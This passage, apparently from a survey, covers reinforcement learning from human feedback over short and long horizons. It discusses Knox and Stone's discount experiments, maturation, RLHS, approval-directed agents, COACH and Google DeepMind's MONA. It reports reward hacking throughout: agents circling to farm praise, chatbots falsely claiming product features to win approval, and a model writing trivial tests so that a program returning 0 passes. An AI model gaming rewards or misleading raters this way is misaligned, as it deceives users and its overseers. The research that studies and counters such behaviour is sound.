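At a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring constants, the multiplier is 9 for one step of lookahead, 1.4 for five and 0.5 for ten. In the warehouse, a robot that wrongly values an open corridor at 0 prefers to deliver the single parcel if it looks one step ahead. If it looks three steps ahead, it sees two of the deliveries beyond the corridor, which are worth more than that parcel.

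*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites experiments in which looking several steps ahead did clearly better, especially when researchers combined reinforcement learning with tree search. But to look ahead, the learner needs a model of what its actions do or the freedom to try them.

### Why designers kept the horizon short

Most early projects on human feedback used low discount factors, which seems odd if looking ahead helps. Knox and Stone pointed out this pattern in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and offered the explanation that people praise more than they punish.

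In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

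This is a problem when the task ends at a goal and the agent adds up its feedback. Suppose the agent can walk in a circle and earn more praise than punishment on each lap, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. With a discount factor of 1, circling forever has an infinite return. Reaching the goal stops the praise, so the agent will avoid the goal however large the reward for reaching it.

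Discounting helps prevent circling only if it is strong enough. If a circuit earns 0.5 per step on average, circling is worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 at 0.9. Reaching a goal one step away for a single reward of 10 is better only if the discount factor is below 0.95. At a discount factor of 0, the agent doesn't add up praise over time, so it has no reason to circle for it.

The performance difference lemma helps to explain what goes wrong. On a lap that ends where it began, the values cancel, so the undiscounted advantages add up to the lap's true reward. If the task gives no reward for circling, a labeller whose scores were exact advantages would give the lap a total of 0, because the penalties for moving away from the goal would balance the praise for moving towards it. A labeller who praises progress but forgets to punish retreat gives the lap a positive total, even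 if all the praise was deserved.

Knox and Stone first tested this with the labels held fixed. They took 19 models of human feedback from earlier Mountain Car sessions and trained agents on each with 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. They cut off any attempt that lasted 400 steps. With a discount factor of 1, agents trained on all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, and at 0.99 this happened with 18 of them. Yet with every model, agents trained with a discount factor of 1 earned more predicted praise per attempt than agents trained with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five went round in circles.

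The trainers in those sessions had been teaching a TAMER agent, which responds only to immediate feedback, so they may have adapted their feedback to it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 cells to reach water, which took at least 19 steps. Each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, and trainers gave feedback with two keys, as in TAMER. Training stopped after the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

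The experiment compared discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, with seven to ten trainers for each. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The reported significance tests fit the following numbers of agents that reached the goal all five times:

| Discount factor | Fully successful agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 |

The groups were small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance. The difference between 0 and 1 could not.

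The balance of praise and punishment also supports the explanation. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that reached it. Some trainers seem to have noticed the problem. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked.

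Knox and Stone's papers give conflicting figures for the share of trainers who created a positive circuit. The figure to use is 83.3 per cent, because 35 of the 42 models of trainers' feedback in the original experiment contained at least one such circuit. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) gives 66.7 per cent, apparently by mistake, as that was the share of trainers who gave more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone's later journal article gives 86.6 per cent in its preview of the results, but no whole number of trainers out of 42 comes to that percentage, and the article's results section again gives 35 of 42.

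The count covers circuits that an agent with a discount factor of 1 could exploit, whether or not any agent circled during training. Half of the trainers who mostly punished also created such a circuit.

A short horizon therefore keeps the agent from exploiting its trainers' frequent praise, but it makes the agent depend on their foresight. Knox and Stone also note that it makes more work for the trainers, who have to manage the agent's every move because they can't simply reward it for reaching the goal. The agent can collect praise along the way only when praise comes at many steps, so the problem doesn't arise for a language model that earns a single reward for a finished answer.

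### A task that never ends

In the 2013 paper, Knox and Stone removed the final state. When the agent reached the water, it went straight back to the start and kept receiving feedback, so reaching the goal no longer deprived it of future praise. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a generally positive trainer does not change which policy is best.

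Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's model of the trainer with a standard planning method called value iteration. It works as follows:

1. The trainer's key presses update TAMER's model, $\hat H(s,a)$.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, the planner updates the value of all 30 cells:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right].$$

3. At each move, the agent takes the action with the highest value inside the brackets.

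Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The researchers gave the agent these probabilities, which describe the layout of the grid, so it had to learn only what the trainer wanted. The planner made about 40 full updates per move, so the agent's behaviour was close to the best possible for the feedback it had received so far.

With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal all five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The differences between discount factors below 1 were not significant. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward, apart from work with very short time steps.

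They then changed the surroundings for the agents that had trained successfully. Of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal within 100 steps from every one of ten cells off the best route. When an obstacle blocked that route, nine of the 19 still reached the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at lower discount factors. The far-sighted agents seem to have learned something about where the goal was, as well as which way to turn in each cell. But more than half of them failed to get round the obstacle, and agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice in the cells off the route.

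The method also relied on a grid small enough to update in full. Knox and Stone built a second version that planned only along paths from the agent's current position, as a learner in a large environment would have to. Half of the agents using the full planner first reached the goal within about 70 steps, compared with about 250 for the new version. They suspect that praise again caused the problem by raising the values of nearby cells, which the planner updated most often, so that the agent kept returning to places it already knew.

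In the later article, they recommended short horizons for practical systems of the time and long horizons for research.

### Tests an evaluator can run

A delayed-payoff task offers a small reward now or a larger one later, and the evaluator can lengthen the delay until the policy stops waiting. If the choice is between a reward of 1 now and 3 later, a policy that is optimal for a discount factor of 0.5 waits at most one step, compared with 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 109 for 0.99. The test should also include tasks in which taking the immediate reward is best in the long run. A policy that fails these may have learned to wait regardless of the reward, or it may have a more basic problem than short-sightedness.

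Comparing how often the policy matches the labels with its total return can show whether the labels are limiting it. The evaluator also needs the labeller's own return and an estimate of the best possible return, perhaps from a planner in a simulator.

| Agreement with the labeller | Return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the best possible | No sign of short-sightedness |
| High | Close to the labeller's, but far below the best | The labeller is near-sighted or has a poor plan |
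| Low | Above the labeller's | The policy has found something the labeller missed, or is exploiting a flaw in the reward |
| Low | Below the labeller's | The policy has not learned the labels, or the objective conflicts with them |

In Frye and Feige's garden, a perfect copy of the labeller's policy would have agreed with every demonstration but collected fewer than half as many waterings as the RL agent, so a test of agreement alone would not have detected the shortfall.

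Another test is to change the horizon. If the warehouse robot has one step left, it should deliver. With two steps left, delivering and clearing both earn 1. With three or four, it should clear, which earns 2 or 3. A policy that can observe the remaining time but makes the same choice throughout is not taking the horizon into account. Frye and Feige's clockwise labeller would fail this test, because its routine suited endless work but the runs lasted ten steps.

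To find out whether the labeller or the objective is at fault, the evaluator should change one and hold the other fixed:

1. Ask the labeller which action is best at the start point, without showing what follows. If the labeller says "clear" and the robot still delivers, the labeller's foresight isn't the problem.
2. If the labeller says "deliver", show each option through to the end and ask again. A change of mind means that the labeller hadn't foreseen the result.
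3. Keep the recorded scores and retrain with a higher discount factor, as Knox and Stone did in Mountain Car. If the robot now clears, the old objective was ignoring useful information in the scores. If it starts to circle, the scores are not suitable for adding up.
4. Keep the training method and replace the labels with correct long-run judgements, in a simulated task small enough for somebody to calculate them. If the robot now clears, the original labels were at fault. If it still delivers, the fault is in the training.

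The third step doesn't apply to behaviour cloning, which has no discount factor to change. Where it does apply, labellers may adapt to the agent they are training, so the evaluator should repeat any promising result with people who train the new version from the start.

The evaluator should also repeat the tests whenever the learner gets better at maximising its objective, because a flaw in the objective can go unnoticed until a better optimiser exploits it. Knox and Stone found an example when they added a failure state to the grid. In the version that ended at the goal or at the failure state, agents with the weaker planner reached the goal more often than agents with the full one. They suspect that the weaker planner was worse at finding the positive circuits.

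## Judging actions by what followed them

A labeller who would tell the robot to deliver may change their mind after watching it clear the corridor and then make three deliveries. Designers can therefore have labellers judge an action together with its results during training. Labellers then need less foresight, but someone has to produce the results, and a bad action may still appear to have turned out well.

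### Maturation

In maturation, Frye and Feige lengthen Parenting's clips stage by stage. Each stage has its own policy, and $\pi_T$ learns from clips of $T$ steps:

1. The agent records pairs of one-step clips that start in the same situation. In one clip it takes the action that $\pi_1$ rates highest. In the other it takes a different action, drawn according to $\pi_1$'s probabilities.
2. The labeller picks the better clip in each pair. These choices train $\pi_1$ until it settles.
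3. The agent copies $\pi_1$ to make $\pi_2$ and records two-step clips. It chooses the first action with $\pi_2$, in the same two ways, and the second with $\pi_1$.
4. The labeller's choices between these clips train $\pi_2$ only.
5. Once $\pi_2$ settles, the agent copies it to make $\pi_3$ and records three-step clips, using $\pi_3$, then $\pi_2$, then $\pi_1$. Each later stage adds one more step.

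Parenting's loss attributes the labeller's choice entirely to the first action. This is reasonable because earlier stages have already settled the later actions, so the two clips differ only in where the first action led. People can track a separate measure of a policy's performance to decide whether it has settled. The agent gains nothing by exploiting this measure, because it isn't used in training.

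Frye and Feige use chess to explain why the later actions must come from earlier policies. Suppose the labeller can see only one move ahead. If $\pi_2$ chose both moves of a two-move clip, the second might set up a checkmate that comes after the clip ends. The labeller would not see the point of that move and might reject the clip, even if the first move was excellent. If $\pi_1$ chooses the second move, the clip ends with something the labeller can appreciate, because $\pi_1$ was trained on the labeller's judgements of single moves. The labeller then needs only to recognise a better result, without understanding the plan behind it.

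### The warehouse robot, stage by stage

A labeller who would leave the robot idle in an open corridor therefore prefers the one delivery at the start point. Longer clips can change this choice even if the labeller never thinks of a better plan.

For each clip, the labeller adds the rewards shown to what the labeller's own plan would earn afterwards. Here the second part is always 0, because nothing is left to earn after the single delivery, and in the corridor the labeller would leave the robot idle.

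| Clip length | Deliver first | Clear first | Labeller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Deliver |
| 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Either |
| 3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Clear |
| 4 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Clear |

During the first stage, the robot sometimes clears the corridor as its alternative action, so it can also record one-step clips inside. The labeller prefers delivering to idling there, so $\pi_1$ learns to deliver. Clearing therefore earns 1 at the second stage, which ties it with delivering. The tie trains $\pi_2$ to give both actions equal probabilities at the start point, and clearing wins at the third stage.

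If the later actions came from the labeller's plan instead, the robot would idle in the corridor in every clip, and clearing would lose however long the clips were.

### Why this is value iteration

Frye and Feige prove that maturation carries out value iteration, the planning method in Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER, through the labeller's choices.

Let $V_p$ be the value of a situation under the labeller's own policy. The labeller prefers the clip with the larger total advantage, which in a deterministic world is

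$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} + V_p(s_T) - V_p(s_0).$$

Both clips start in $s_0$, so the last term doesn't affect the choice. With one-step clips, the labeller's choices train $\pi_1$ to maximise $r_0 + V_p(s_1)$. We call the maximum $V_1(s_0)$.

In a two-step clip, $\pi_1$ takes the second action and maximises $r_1 + V_p(s_2)$, so everything after the first action is worth $V_1(s_1)$. The labeller's choices therefore train $\pi_2$ to maximise $r_0 + V_1(s_1)$. The same argument works at every later stage:

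$$V_T(s) = \max_{a}\left[r(s,a) + V_{T-1}(s')\right], \qquad V_0 = V_p,$$

where $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to. This is the value iteration update. $V_T$ is the return from following $\pi_T, \pi_{T-1}, \dots, \pi_1$ in turn and then the labeller's policy. If the discount factor is below 1, each stage multiplies the largest possible error in the values by at most that factor. Four stages at 0.9 guarantee a reduction of only about a third. In a task of fixed length, clips as long as the task remove the labeller's plan from the calculation altogether.

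The proof assumes that the labeller never makes mistakes, that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and that each policy has converged in every relevant situation before the next stage begins. Errors at one stage affect all later stages, because an earlier policy finishes every clip. If each policy's choices are up to $\varepsilon$ worse than the best available, the undiscounted return after $T$ stages can fall short by $T\varepsilon$.

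Chance can also mislead labellers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of buying a lottery ticket, which looks like a good decision if the ticket wins. A labeller who sees one lucky clip may approve an action that usually fails.

### The garden experiment

Frye and Feige tested maturation in their plant-watering gridworld. They compared it with the labeller's clockwise routine, which produced about two waterings per run, and with reinforcement learning, which produced more than five. The garden has $2^{13}$, or 8,192, combinations of dry and watered plants, and each watered plant has a 5 per cent chance of drying out at every step.

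The agent made 1,000 queries at each clip length from one to four. With one-step clips, the labeller prefers watering a dry plant even if the agent has to step anticlockwise to reach it. The agent can therefore learn to break the routine for one step, or for two with longer clips. Its score rose well above the labeller's and approached that of reinforcement learning. Frye and Feige repeated the experiment three times and averaged each score over 1,000 runs.

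Plants dry out at random, so the agent succeeded in a world that the proof does not cover. But the perfect programmed labeller counted only real waterings, and the garden contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered to an agent standing in it. Frye and Feige removed the bucket for the reinforcement learning agent and left it in place for maturation. Unlike their labeller, a person watching through the agent's camera might mistake the bucket's effect for real watering.

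The agent needed 4,000 answers to learn this small garden, which would take about three to six hours at the three to five seconds per choice that labellers took in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Faculty's *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a post by the company where Frye and Feige worked, says that researchers still needed to test the method in more complex environments and check whether it used human input efficiently enough to be practical. Nobody appears to have published a test of maturation with real people since.

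### Letting an expert finish the run

An older method measures the results instead of asking a labeller to compare them. Ross and Bagnell (2014) used it in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* to correct a weakness of DAgger, which treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. For example, if a car learning to drive beside a cliff goes over the edge, the expert's best action from then on is to steer straight ahead, which is very easy to copy. A learner that only tries to agree with the expert may therefore drive off the cliff.

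Their method, AggreVaTe, scores actions by cost-to-go, the total cost from the present step to the end of the task. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts the task with its current policy. In the first round the expert usually drives instead.
2. At a randomly chosen step, the learner tries an action, which may also be random.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. The designer records the situation, the step, the action and the cost from that step onwards.
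5. After many such runs, the designer adds the records to those from earlier rounds and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

A simple way to do the last step is to fit a model that predicts each action's cost-to-go and choose the action with the lowest prediction. For the warehouse robot, rewards count as negative costs. One trial of clearing earns 3 if the expert would then make the three deliveries, but 0 if the expert would idle in the corridor, in which case the robot goes on delivering. AggreVaTe gives the robot one round of improvement on the expert, whereas in maturation the robot's own earlier improved policies finish the run.

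Let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps and $\pi^*$ the expert's policy. With unlimited data and a suitable learning algorithm, the average cost of the learned policies approaches a level no higher than

$$J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the extra cost-to-go per step, on average, that the best policy the learner can represent adds by not always choosing the lowest-cost action. If it is 0.01, the learned policies' total cost over 100 steps is at most 1 higher than the expert's. DAgger's guarantee assumes the worst cost for every error, whereas AggreVaTe measures the cost of each one, so a harmless disagreement adds almost nothing and a fall adds a lot.

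The expert's skill can make this measurement misleading. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short road with a cliff on either side and a longer, safer road. An expert who can drive the short road will finish quickly, so entering it appears to be a good choice. A learner who can't drive that well will take the short road and eventually fall. To avoid this, Ross and Bagnell suggest letting the learner finish the run with its own policy, starting from situations that a good policy would reach. The result depends on how closely those starting situations match the ones a good policy visits.

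AggreVaTe also gets less data from each run than DAgger does. A 100-step run gives DAgger up to 100 labelled actions, but gives AggreVaTe only one estimate. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the policy with AggreVaTe, but they report no experiments of their own. The expert can also state the expected cost instead of finishing the run. This would keep the robot from falling, but training would again depend on how well the expert can predict what follows an action.

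### Showing raters a simulated outcome

The results of a language model's answer often come after the conversation, when the user acts on the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulated outcome of a chatbot's advice before asking them to judge the advice. They call this hindsight feedback.

Their main experiment used a shopping chatbot. A customer is choosing between three products and needs one feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot knows each product's price and eight features, while the customer has to ask. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second about 0.77.

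A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it gave this preference right after the conversations, whereas with partial hindsight it first found out whether the purchase had the required feature. The researchers used each set of 10,000 preference examples to train chatbots with either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

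The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

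Chatbots trained on immediate feedback learned to please customers by making false claims. In one example, a customer bought a \$1,010 television because the chatbot wrongly said it had 8K resolution. Its product information did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a \$1,438 television that did have 8K resolution.

Hindsight helps even if the simulator is not very accurate. A rater who has to predict the outcome relies partly on what the chatbot said, so a chatbot can get a better rating by raising expectations. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so exaggeration can't change the outcome the simulator gives for a purchase. Using even the small model to simulate outcomes improved the true score.

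Hindsight has to extend far enough, though. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees $N$ steps into the future, the difference in return between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. The theory assumes that the rater sees what really follows, so the limit does not include additional error from the simulator.

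Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained from Llama-3-8B with DPO on 200 people. Each person used one chatbot, rated it, learned whether their purchase, if any, met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
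| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same, but their later ratings differ by more than a point. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to whether advice helped. However, the training feedback came from a simulated customer, not from people. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and 95 per cent of its actions matched people's. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A model that agreed with the majority 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right about a third of the time.

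### Can people judge longer clips?

Slightly longer clips are easier to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that the agent learned much more per clip from longer clips than from single frames, although less per frame. Shortening clips to less than one or two seconds did not save labellers much time. In the Atari game Qbert, agents trained on real people's choices never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were too short to understand.

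Much longer clips take more time to compare. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of a labelling system for robot videos, participants compared 115 pairs of complete pick-and-place runs in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. That is 47 to 63 seconds per pair, including the time to learn the system and load the videos. At this rate, the 4,000 comparisons in the garden experiment would take 52 to 70 hours.

People's answers may also become less reliable. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trained agents on the preferences of four users and found that performance began to decline once fewer than 75 per cent of a user's answers matched the true reward. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave agents real-time feedback, and some scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different moments. Neither experiment tested maturation, where such mistakes would also affect the policies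 that finish later clips.

Maturation also assumes that labellers take account of where a clip ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash at high speed, and in the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because it stops before the crash, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

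Researchers collected people's choices between clips in a grid world and compared two explanations for them. One was that people add up the rewards in each clip. The other was that people judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones, which is the same as comparing the clips' total advantages under the best policy. The second explanation predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

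This supports Frye and Feige's idea that people judge by advantage, but their labeller used its own flawed policy as the standard rather than the best policy. Labellers who knew the best policy's values would favour clearing the corridor after seeing a one-step clip, so they would not need maturation. If labellers counted only the rewards in the clip, maturation could still work if the clips were long enough to include the deliveries. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and how the question is asked can influence which standard people use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies this using clips three actions long.

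A designer can check labellers' consistency by showing them some pairs twice, as FARPLS did with ten pairs. If answers become slower and less consistent as clips get longer, the extra length may be adding more delay and error than useful information. Longer steps, each a complete task such as "clear the corridor", would reduce the number of stages.

### Carrying out the actions or simulating them

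A labeller can see what follows an action only if the agent takes it or somebody simulates it. Maturation brings back some of the danger that guidance queries remove. The agent starts recording only on steps where it has not paused for guidance, so nobody checks the first action of a clip beforehand. Suppose the robot's policy gives delivering a probability of 0.6, clearing 0.3 and crossing the stairwell 0.1. When it records an alternative to delivering, it has a 25 per cent chance of crossing. Earlier guidance may have lowered that probability, but the designer still has to block dangerous actions during recording.

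*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) trained a simulator on 160 person-hours of safe exploration by people, who then spent 10 person-hours scoring simulated behaviour. On an object-collecting task, the resulting agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining unsafe events were mistakes people made while exploring.

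However, *PlayWorld* (2026), a paper on video models that predict the results of a robot's actions, warns that small simulator errors can quickly lead to false predictions when a robot handles objects. These false predictions can change which policy appears best. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only a changed policy visits. This would be a particular problem for maturation, which changes the policy at every stage. The survey describes one remedy, World-VLA-Loop, which keeps training the simulator on the updated policy's behaviour.

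If a policy does well in simulation but worse on the real robot, or if the ranking of policies changes between the two, that is a warning sign that the simulator is inaccurate. A designer can check for this using actions known to be safe, but that doesn't test the simulator's predictions about dangerous actions.

### Results that only look good

A labeller who sees an outcome can still miss what is wrong with it. Liang and colleagues describe a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at \$770 and \$950. The chatbot said that only the \$950 one had them, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight would confirm that the racks were adjustable without revealing that the cheaper dishwasher had them too, so the customer would have no reason to complain.

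A labeller who saw more of what followed would notice this mistake, but an agent may also change what the labeller sees, as in the garden example with the bucket. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA* that reward hacking came back when approval depended on outcomes. Longer clips give an agent more steps to arrange an ending that looks good.

In practice, approval keeps rising while the real result gets worse, as it did for the shopping chatbots trained on immediate feedback. To notice this, the designer needs a measure that the agent can't influence and the labeller doesn't use. For the warehouse, someone who has not seen the clips could count the parcels at their destinations.

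## Judging actions by what the labeller expects to follow

A labeller can also judge an action in advance, by what they expect to follow from it. The agent then has less to gain from arranging results that look good. But the labeller again needs foresight, and may not reward good actions they don't understand.

### The action a person would rate highest

Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, the agent estimates how a person would rate each possible action after a few hours of thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The person rarely has to rate anything, because the agent predicts the ratings. TAMER works similarly, but its trainers react within a second or so.

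Such an agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the labeller, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano gives several reasons to want one anyway. One person can oversee many agents, and the imagined labeller can use computers and assistants as well as extra time. The labeller can also judge very small decisions. For instance, a person might rate a chess program's choices of which lines of play to examine next, rather than its moves. Many good small choices could add up to much better chess than the person plays.

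Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If the labeller is careless, the agent does mediocre work and somebody notices, whereas an agent with the wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem.

The labeller has to choose the rating scale carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under it, and believes the labeller knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the labeller gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the labeller instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for a needless detour, driving across has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour. Christiano also suggests rating an action by whether it was the best choice given what the agent knew.

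One objection is that the labeller may give a high rating to an action they misunderstand, and an agent that searches for high ratings will tend to find such actions. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal steps subject to approval too, so that it looks for errors in the ratings only if the labeller would approve of looking. He accepts that this is difficult if designers find the agent by a search that gives them little control over its internal workings. Much neural network training is a search of this kind.

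An agent's predicted ratings can also differ from the person's real ones for actions unlike those in its tests, even if it predicted every test rating correctly. Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating makes this worse, because it favours actions that the agent has overrated. If a technical plan relies on ideas the person has never encountered, there may be no rating to predict until the person learns them.

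### Feedback that depends on how the learner behaves

The score people give an action depends on how the learner has behaved before, which makes these scores more useful for long-run learning than they first appear. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through green cells, and scored each move on a slider from −50 to 50.

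The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs it walked straight through the green cells, made a detour round them or took the shortest permitted route, depending on the group. In the third run every dog made the detour, so all the participants scored the same first move.

| The dog's first two runs | Mean score for the first move of the detour |
|---|---|
| Through the green cells | 9.8 |
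| Detour | −18.3 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

On average, people rewarded the move when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. As a policy improves, an action's advantage changes in a similar way. Delivering the single parcel is better than average for a warehouse robot that chooses at random, but worse than average for one that always clears the corridor.

The scores were not exact advantages, though. If they had been, a dog that repeated its usual detour would have received 0 and a dog that had got worse would have received the lowest score, but the scores in these two cases did not differ significantly.

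MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, on this idea. When the trainer gives score $f$ to action $a$ in situation $s$, the method changes the policy's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction in which $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ rises fastest, so a positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. If the scores equal the advantages, this is a policy gradient method, and it converges to a policy that no small change would improve. Like TAMER, the method never adds up future scores.

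Under COACH, trainers can praise an action less as the learner gets used to taking it. TAMER fits a fixed score to each action, so fading praise can lower the score even if the trainer's opinion of the action hasn't changed. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned a behaviour for this reason. Scores also go out of date as the learner improves. Praise for delivering the parcel may be right for a beginner but would mislead a robot that has since learned to clear the corridor.

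### MONA's objective

COACH uses the labeller's foresight to make learning easier. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use it to prevent reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly but is not what the designer wanted. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, where getting the high score takes at least two actions.

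In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big].$$

The expectation covers everything the agent goes on to earn. MONA replaces it with a score from the labeller, $r^A$:

$$r(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a).$$

This score, called non-myopic approval, represents how much the labeller expects the action to help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic, as in TAMER, so later approval doesn't count.

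| The robot's action | Immediate reward | Approval | MONA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear the corridor | 0 | Estimated worth of an open corridor | The same estimate |
| Cross the stairwell | −10 | 0 | −10 |

An open corridor is worth 3, but the robot will clear it if the labeller values it above 1. The labeller can therefore undervalue it by almost 2 without changing the robot's choice.

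The labeller's approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. The labeller may read the agent's explanation of its plan, consult forecasters or spend thousands of hours on research, but may not carry out the action and score the result. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude scores for individual steps that are derived from final results, which some methods for training language models use.

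### What the agent has an incentive to influence

The paper's main theorem is about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if the arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the immediate situation, which affects the next one, and so on to the end of the task. Each situation also affects a reward, and training adds up all the rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. MONA counts only the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control those two and the immediate situation, but no later situation or reward.

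Approval is on that list, so the agent still has an incentive to make its present action look better than it is, but it has no incentive to use that action to set up a later deception of the labeller. The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained agent can do things that training never rewarded.

### Writing tests, then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the main comparison for each task, both methods received the same feedback at every step. They differed only in whether rewards from later steps affected the training of earlier ones.

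In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests for a program and then writing the program. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, and the program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with a separate set of reliable tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

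A model can exploit this task by writing tests that are correct but too easy. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, gave Filan an example in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025). If the program has to count something in a list, the model tests only an empty list and then writes a program that always returns 0.

In ordinary training, this trade increased the total reward. The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, so lowering that rating by 0.5 reduced the total by only 0.05, while passing one more test out of ten added 0.1. Longer programs also lost points, which further favoured a program that always returns 0. Under MONA, the program's reward could not make up for a lower rating of the tests.

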